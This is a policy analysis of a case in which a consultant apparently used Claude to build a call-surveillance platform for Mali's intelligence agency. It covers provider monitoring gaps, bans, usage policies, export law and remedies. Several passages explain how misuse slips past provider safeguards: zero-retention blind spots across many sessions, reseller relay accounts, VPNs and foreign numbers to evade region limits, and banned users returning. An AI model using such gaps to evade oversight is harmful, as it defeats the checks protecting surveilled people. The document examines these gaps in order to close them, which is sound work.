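| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from China's Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |

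The gap used to be wider. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, open models took until July 2024 to catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, released by OpenAI in early 2023. The gap also changes with each release. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model appeared in October, Artificial Analysis scored it above Claude Fable 5.1 and below only Claude Opus 5.5. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had moved well ahead of it, with 368 points to Kimi's 337 on the index Raschka used.

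Anyone who wanted to repeat the consultant's project could now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. On this index at least, it scores higher than any public version of Claude that the consultant could have used. By Raschka's estimate, no public closed model reached its score until the start of September 2026, and Anthropic had disrupted all its surveillance cases by the end of July.

One person could not easily run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even if each took up only half a byte, the model would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a single processor has. A consultant would more likely rent it over the internet, which Willison says Moonshot offers at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But the company renting out the model could choose to monitor the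 work.

Losing access to the best closed models still sets a user back. If open-weight models also trail by four months on task length, they can finish tasks only about half as long, given the doubling time Malo and colleagues calculated. That could cause serious trouble in the middle of a difficult project, but the user would have to wait only about four months for an open-weight model as good as the one they lost.

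### Conversations the provider doesn't keep

Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store their requests or the answers after responding. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists exceptions. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automatic systems flag it, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

The filters can therefore still catch an openly harmful request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back to earlier work that no filter flagged. If a customer asks for a call-record search in the first session and a watch list in the fortieth, the first 39 sessions are gone by the time the watch list makes the purpose clear. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in the company's existing checks for such customers, which look at each interaction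 separately.

The consultant probably had no zero-retention agreement. Anthropic calls the consultant a "subscriber", and its individual subscription plans don't qualify for zero retention, even for work in Claude Code. If the consultant had one of those plans, Anthropic would have had at least some stored conversations to examine.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule reduces this blind spot only for the Fable and Mythos models. It wouldn't apply to a business customer doing similar work with Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the models involved in all the surveillance cases.

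The rule met resistance even for the strongest models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that companies including Microsoft restricted their staff's use of the models because of it. Less than three months after introducing the rule, Anthropic promised its system of customer-held logs and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5.1 until that system was ready. Anthropic's examples of what the system is meant to detect include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Surveillance isn't among them, though the list may not be complete.

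OpenAI would learn somewhat more under its planned system. It would receive a signal with the type and severity of the suspected misuse, and could act on it, but its staff couldn't read the conversation unless the customer chose to share it. If the customer were the wrongdoer, OpenAI could still suspend the account, but it would have to rely on the automatic signal. A telecoms company wrongly flagged by the system would have to hand over confidential work to clear its name.

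### Access through another company

Customers can also buy Claude through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services, the cloud company processes the customer's data and keeps anything it retains in its own environment. Anthropic then depends partly on that company to notice misuse across a long project.

Unofficial resellers can also make it hard for a provider to tell what each user is doing. Anthropic found that one account in its biological cases was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic could read the messages, but the account's history mixed the customers' work together and no longer showed what any one person was working on.

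### What Microsoft found without reading customer content

Government contracts can leave a supplier knowing very little about what its customer does. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing Palestinian civilians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft blocks Israeli military's access to some cloud services*, 2025). Microsoft's terms prohibit uses that facilitate "the mass surveillance of civilian populations". PC Gamer noted that Microsoft's earlier reviews of its dealings with the Israeli military had found nothing wrong.

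Microsoft opened another review but did not look at the stored calls, because it doesn't access customers' content in this kind of investigation. It instead examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including details of the defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September it announced that it was disabling certain ministry subscriptions. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, the law firm Covington later completed the investigation without changing those factual findings.

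Business records can show how much storage a customer uses, where it is and which services the customer pays for, but not whose calls are stored there. A large archive might hold hospital scans or satellite pictures instead. Microsoft learned what to look for from journalists, then found enough evidence in its own records to act. A provider that promises not to read its customers' data can still enforce its rules, but it may depend on outsiders to discover violations.

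Microsoft had not read what its customer stored on its services, but it could cut off those services while the customer was using them. In Mali, Anthropic had access to the conversations in which the consultant designed the platform, but it hosted none of the finished system and so could not shut it down. A cloud customer can still move its data to another company or to its own machines, and Lakana 360 was reportedly on ANSE's machines already.

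### What a ban and a public report can still do

Anthropic's ban probably affected maintenance first. A platform connected to three phone networks and several state registries needs regular repairs. If a mobile operator changes the format of its call records, for example, the platform may lose data or attach calls to the wrong number until somebody fixes it. A consultant who relied on Claude for most of the programming may struggle to fix such faults alone. This could also harm the people in the database, because a badly maintained platform may keep producing dossiers from faulty data.

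Banned users sometimes return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists unauthorised access to Claude, and the developer was back within days. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by the Chinese company Alibaba, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. The consultant has fewer resources than Alibaba but needs only one account. Anthropic doesn't say whether the consultant has tried to return.

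Publishing the case can help people whom a ban doesn't. Other AI companies can look for similar projects on their own services, engineers at Mali's mobile operators can check what equipment has access to their networks, and a journalist can decide to meet a source without carrying a phone. Investigators and reporters who find the name "Lakana 360" in a budget or an email now know what it refers to. But publication also warned ANSE and the consultant, who may have become more careful about what they write down.

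Anthropic may also hold evidence that a court could use. The consultant's conversations could show who wanted the court-order check removed and what reason they gave, which the published summary doesn't establish. But if the two-year limit for flagged conversations applies here, Anthropic may delete most of this material by the middle of 2028, and it doesn't say whether it has preserved any for longer. The conversations would mostly show how the consultant designed the platform, so to prove that ANSE used it against a particular person, a lawyer would need ANSE's own records or a witness from inside the agency.

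### Would earlier detection have changed the result?

Anthropic doesn't describe the order in which the consultant built the platform. The sequence below is a plausible one.

| Stage of the work | What Anthropic could see | What a ban would take away |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and searching call records | Code that a billing department might also want | Nearly all of Claude's help |
| Adding voice matching, watch lists and registry links | A combination of features that few businesses need | Help with the remaining features |
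| Removing the court-order check | A request to drop a legal control | Final changes and testing |
| After delivery | Only what the consultant brings back for repair | Maintenance and new features |

In the closest example of earlier detection, Anthropic caught the surveillance vendor S2T at the pilot stage and banned it. The ban may have protected some of the people later stages would have targeted. But S2T already had surveillance products and presumably its own engineers, so it could have continued without Claude.

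An early ban would probably have hurt the consultant more, because the project seems to have had no other engineers. The consultant could still have turned to an open-weight model, which in early 2026 would have been a few months behind, or ANSE could have gone to an established vendor. Most likely, Mali would have got its platform later, at a higher price or with fewer features. Even a six-month delay would have mattered to anyone ANSE profiled during that time.

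Acting earlier also means acting on weaker evidence. If Anthropic banned everyone who asked for help searching call records, it would cut off telecoms engineers, fraud investigators and academics long before it found another Lakana 360. The combination of features in the second stage is a much better reason to investigate, and a ban at that point would still have denied the consultant a good deal of help. The request to remove the court-order check was probably the clearest warning, but by then the dossier component existed, and making a check optional is a small change that many programmers could make by hand.

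## Which rules apply, and who should decide what a state may build?

Anthropic could close the consultant's account because the consultant had broken a contract. Everyone who uses Claude accepts the company's rules, and Anthropic can enforce them without going to court or showing that the user committed a crime. Public law, such as export controls and human-rights standards, affects the case much less directly.

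### What the contract forbids

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page that tracks changes to the company's terms. The policy prohibits tracking people's movements, communications or associations without their consent, including through previously collected data. It also prohibits building or improving the surveillance capabilities of tools designed for such tracking. Other clauses cover dossiers compiled to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm" and police uses that impair civil liberties or human rights.

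Lakana 360, as Anthropic describes it, would clearly have broken the current policy even if the consultant had left the court-order check in place. The main test is whether the person being tracked agreed, and the ban expressly includes monitoring in police investigations.

The consultant was working under an earlier version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which prohibited tracking someone's location or communications without consent but had no clause on building surveillance tools. A programmer could have argued that writing software doesn't track anybody. The policy also banned nearly all official police uses, which might have covered ANSE anyway. Anthropic reworded the police rules in August 2025, and its *Usage policy update* describes this as a clarification that didn't change what was allowed. In its account of the surveillance cases, Anthropic summarises its policy but doesn't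 quote the clauses it applied to the consultant.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025, allows contracts with different terms for "carefully selected" government bodies, for example for foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic considers an agency's legal powers, its safeguards, its willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight it has. ANSE's founding ordinance names no outside supervisor, so the agency would do badly on oversight. Even with an exception, it could not have got permission for Lakana 360, because exceptions do not lift the ban on domestic surveillance.

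The consultant probably shouldn't have had an account. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* listed all seven of Mali's neighbours in April 2026, but not Mali. Burkina Faso and Niger are on the list and are also under military rule, so that can't be the whole reason for Mali's exclusion. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as general grounds for excluding places.

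Users of the Claude website must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. A consultant in Bamako could have used a foreign number and a VPN, as the Iranian propaganda staff did. Anthropic accused the two Iranian units behind the Arman tools of breaking its rules on supported regions, but it doesn't accuse anyone of this in the Mali case or explain why not.

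### Other providers' terms

Mali does appear in OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*. OpenAI's rules on surveillance have also been looser than Anthropic's. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes an OpenAI ban on the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", but ANSE could have argued that the state had authorised its monitoring. In October 2025 OpenAI adopted a policy that prohibits using its services for national security or intelligence purposes without its review and approval. That would cover ANSE more clearly, but OpenAI could still approve the use, whereas Anthropic's policy rules out domestic surveillance in advance.

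Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, in wording close to Anthropic's. But in February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop surveillance technology that violates international norms. All three companies can change their terms at any time, and a Malian whose calls ANSE recorded isn't a party to any of the contracts.

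### Is the code a controlled export?

Governments require licences to export some surveillance technology, including software sent over the internet. Many of the lists of controlled technology come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to control. In 2019 its members added an entry for software that closely resembles part of Lakana 360. The entry covers software specially designed for law enforcement that takes data obtained from a phone company, searches it by a name, phone number or similar detail, and maps the person's contacts or tracks their movements. The EU and US control lists both include this entry, under the code 5D001.e.

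The entry excludes software specially designed for billing, so two programs with nearly identical code may be treated differently because their makers designed them for different purposes. ANSE's lawyers could make at least two arguments that the entry doesn't apply to Lakana 360. First, the data must come through a "handover interface", the connection a phone company uses to deliver data to the authorities, and ANSE may be tapping the networks some other way. Second, they could argue that an intelligence agency isn't law enforcement.

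A bigger obstacle is that nobody may have exported the platform. The consultant apparently built it in Mali for a Malian customer, and Mali doesn't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Claude's output is the only thing that almost certainly crossed a border. US rules treat sending software abroad as an export, so a prosecutor could argue that Anthropic exported a controlled program one answer at a time. Anthropic could reply that most of the pieces were ordinary code and that the consultant decided what to build from them. US guidance on cloud computing from 2009 and 2011 generally treats the customer, not the cloud provider, as the exporter of the customer's files, but it was written long before cloud services could write those files themselves.

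Under Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation, 2021/821, a government can require a licence for an unlisted "cyber-surveillance item" if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters who discover such a risk through their own checks must tell the authorities. The item must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people through their data. Lakana 360 could fit that definition, but Claude, which most customers use for other things, could not. The consultant in Bamako did not need a licence, but would probably have needed one if they had written the same platform in Paris, with the same assistant, and sent it to Bamako.

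### The EU AI Act's national-security exclusion

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems sold or used in the EU, and some systems whose output is used there. It doesn't appear to cover ANSE's platform. Even if an EU country's intelligence service had commissioned the same dossier writer, the Act wouldn't apply. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor runs them. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still bind the intelligence service.

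The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if the police also used the dossier writer to investigate burglaries, the Act would apply to that use. ANSE's European counterparts therefore have a reason not to share such systems.

The Act has separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models, and these apply to Anthropic because it sells Claude in Europe. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. But the Act defines these as risks with a significant impact on the EU market, so a surveillance platform in West Africa is unlikely to count. The rules may still help indirectly, because a company that improves its monitoring to protect Europeans can also use it to protect Malians.

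### What the mobile operators owe their customers

Lakana 360 can't collect calls without some connection to the phone networks, so the mobile operators may have had more power to prevent harm than Anthropic did. The main international standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should look for harm they may cause or contribute to, prevent it, and help repair it. They should also use their influence to prevent or reduce harm linked to their services through a business partner or government customer. The principles aren't binding law. When national law conflicts with human rights, a company should obey the law but honour the rights as far as it can.

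A mobile operator in Bamako could ask ANSE to put its demand in writing and name the law behind it. The company could then read the demand narrowly, keep its own log of what it hands over, and refer an order for permanent access to its parent company. If ANSE can copy calls without telling the company, the company can't keep that log, which is a strong reason to resist that kind of connection.

Mali has three mobile networks. Orange Mali belongs to Senegal's Sonatel, which the French group Orange controls. A 2017 French law requires very large companies, including Orange, to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious human-rights abuses in their own business and in the companies they control. People who are harmed can sue a company that neglects this duty. Maroc Telecom has had less influence over the second network, its former subsidiary SOTELMA, since the Malian state took a majority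 stake in June. Under the Guiding Principles, a state should take extra care with a company it owns, but here the owner is also the government that wants the data. The third network is Telecel Mali. No public evidence shows what any of the three knew about Lakana 360.

Refusing can be dangerous for local staff. In 2024 Mali detained the chief executive of the Australian mining company Resolute during a tax dispute, so a phone company's managers would have good reason to fear arrest. Leaving the country may not protect customers. Norway's Telenor sold its business in Myanmar in 2022, after the military government pressed it to switch on interception equipment. The sale gave a new owner the records of millions of customers, and campaigners said the buyer's local partner had ties to the military.

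The Guiding Principles also apply to Anthropic, whose product was used to build the platform. The company stopped its involvement, which is part of what companies should do under the principles. Anthropic doesn't say whether it has tried to help anyone in Mali whom the platform may have harmed.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic refused a demand from the US government while the consultant's account may still have been open. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as a US appeals court recorded it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree,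 and it refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", which let the Pentagon remove it from its own systems and bar it from defence contractors' work. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic said publicly that it supported lawful foreign intelligence but would not accept mass domestic surveillance, which it said could undermine democratic freedoms (AI Spectrum India, *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*). The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might restrict its product, and the appeals court accepted this. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US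 government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Two courts have disagreed about the label. In August a federal judge in California found that a parallel designation under a different rule was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to do so (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until the full court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

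### Is Anthropic being consistent?

The National Security Agency belongs to the department Anthropic was fighting. Yet in June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, helping it use the company's Mythos model. Ferreira (2026) covered the report under the headline *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Сизов (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, a Ukrainian summary of the same story, adds that the sources were anonymous and that it was unclear whether the agency was actively using the engineers or the model in hacking operations.

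The arrangement may not have lasted. *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool* reports that the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 later in June, after the US government imposed export restrictions. The agency was using the model at the time to find weaknesses in software. The article is California Telegraph's repost of a story by the Russian state broadcaster RT about a New York Times report.

Critics can fairly ask why a company that banned a consultant for working with Mali's intelligence service sent engineers to America's. Anthropic would answer that it objects to domestic surveillance and never claimed to refuse foreign intelligence work. It had said openly that US agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis and cyber operations. Given this distinction between domestic and foreign targets, it was consistent to reject Lakana 360 and the Pentagon's demand while helping the NSA with foreign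 targets.

However, the distinction is hard to defend to a Malian, because the contract protected Americans from mass surveillance but not Malians whose calls the NSA might collect. Anthropic could reply that a government has more power over people it can arrest, so spying on its own citizens is the greater danger. That is a good reason to treat domestic surveillance as worse, but foreign surveillance can still lead to a drone strike or to an arrest by an allied government.

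Unless Anthropic has changed its written rules, its exceptions for governments wouldn't cover the NSA's use of Mythos. In December 2025 the company said that those exceptions applied only to models at its second safety level, and it had placed its strongest models above that level since May. Anthropic may have given the NSA access on other terms, but outsiders can't read the contract to find out.

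### Who should decide?

One argument for leaving the decision with AI companies is that nobody else can act in time. Anthropic is the only outsider known to have seen the work on Lakana 360 as it happened. Courts can't protect people who don't know that a dossier on them exists, and a new law would take years.

But Anthropic didn't act in time either. It also makes exceptions in private, and it depends on governments for contracts and permission to operate. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warns that the appeals court's ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A smaller provider might give in. These are good reasons not to rely on companies alone, but they don't excuse a company that knowingly builds such a platform because others might.

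A Malian official could object that a foreign company has no standing to overrule a state that is fighting an insurgency. Malians didn't elect Anthropic's managers, and those managers don't face the risk of attack by armed groups. The Pentagon made a similar claim when it demanded "any lawful use", a term that would leave the decision to the government as long as it stayed within the law.

Anthropic only stopped supplying a service, though, and ANSE kept the platform, so Anthropic didn't overrule Mali. The removal of the court-order check is also a poor example of a nation's choice, because the legislature under military rule had required court orders in criminal investigations. A rule allowing "any lawful use" wouldn't have settled the matter, since lawyers could argue either way about whether the court-order requirement binds ANSE.

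The official's complaint would be stronger if ANSE had wanted software that searched only the numbers named in a judge's order and logged every search. Most democracies intercept calls in roughly this way, but Anthropic's policy would still have banned it. A company may refuse police work, just as a printing firm may turn down a government contract. That refusal would be harder to justify if a few foreign companies controlled the only good tools, but at present surveillance vendors sell to governments and open-weight models are only months behind.

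Others think legislatures and courts should set the same limits for every provider. The rules would be public, people could challenge them, and a customer refused by one company couldn't simply go to a less careful competitor. A law could also protect companies from punishment for refusing customers.

One difficulty is deciding which legislature would write the rules. Mali's legislature had already written one, but it didn't stop the platform. The US Congress could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not a Chinese developer or the owner of a downloaded model. The EU excluded national security from its AI Act. American judges reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's powers within a month of each other.

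Even so, a law in the countries where the main providers are based could cover most users of closed models. It could forbid providers from knowingly helping to build tools that search a population's communications without authorisation or a log, and it wouldn't have to ban interception itself. Such a law would be narrower than Anthropic's policy and easier to defend in Bamako, because investigators are held to much the same requirements under Mali's own code. Companies could still refuse more than the law required.

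### Would the proposed remedies have changed the result?

| Remedy | Likely effect in Mali |
|---|---|
| Stricter checks on where users are | Could have denied the consultant an account |
| Checks on who users are | Little, because the consultant was a private person |
| Questions about the customer and purpose of large projects | Some chance of exposing ANSE's role, if the consultant answered honestly |
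| Reports of confirmed cases to a public body | Too late to stop the platform, but could have warned people |
| Limits on releasing open-weight models | Weaker dossiers at most |

Location checks are the only remedy in the table that might have stopped Claude's involvement before it began. Anthropic already restricted use by location, so the useful change would have been to enforce that rule better, perhaps by comparing the user's phone number, payment card and active hours. But this would have caught the consultant for living in Mali, whatever the consultant was building. It would also shut out the Malian lawyer who wants to analyse leaked call records, while a consultant in Dakar could do the same work for ANSE from a supported country.

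An identity check would probably have shown a private consultant with a clean record. A provider would learn more by asking who the consultant's client was once the project combined call records, voice matching and a civil registry. The consultant could have claimed that the client was a telecoms regulator, but would then have had to keep the lie consistent across months of documents and code. If the consultant had named ANSE, Anthropic could have ended the work then. Banks already question customers about unusual payments, but they can ask for invoices, whereas an intelligence service's contractor could say that the contract was secret.

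In its current policy, Anthropic promises to report only one kind of misuse to the authorities, the sexual abuse or exploitation of children. In other cases it decides whom to tell. If companies like Anthropic had a duty to report surveillance projects, they would need to report them to someone other than the customer's own government. A regulator in the United States could receive the reports but might keep quiet about an ally or use the information for its own intelligence. An independent body with a duty to alert the phone companies' foreign owners would be more useful. In the Mali case, Orange might then have learned what the platform was for and checked its equipment in Bamako. If Anthropic caught the consultant before the platform was delivered, the warning could have come in time to affect the platform's connection to the phone networks.

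Rules for open-weight models would have had the least effect. ANSE could write its dossiers with a model released years ago, which no later rule can recall. Some developers forbid surveillance in their licences, but a developer who learned of a breach would have to sue a state agency, probably in Mali. Even if no open-weight model had existed, ANSE could have collected the calls, searched them by phone number and put people on watch lists, because those functions don't need a language model.
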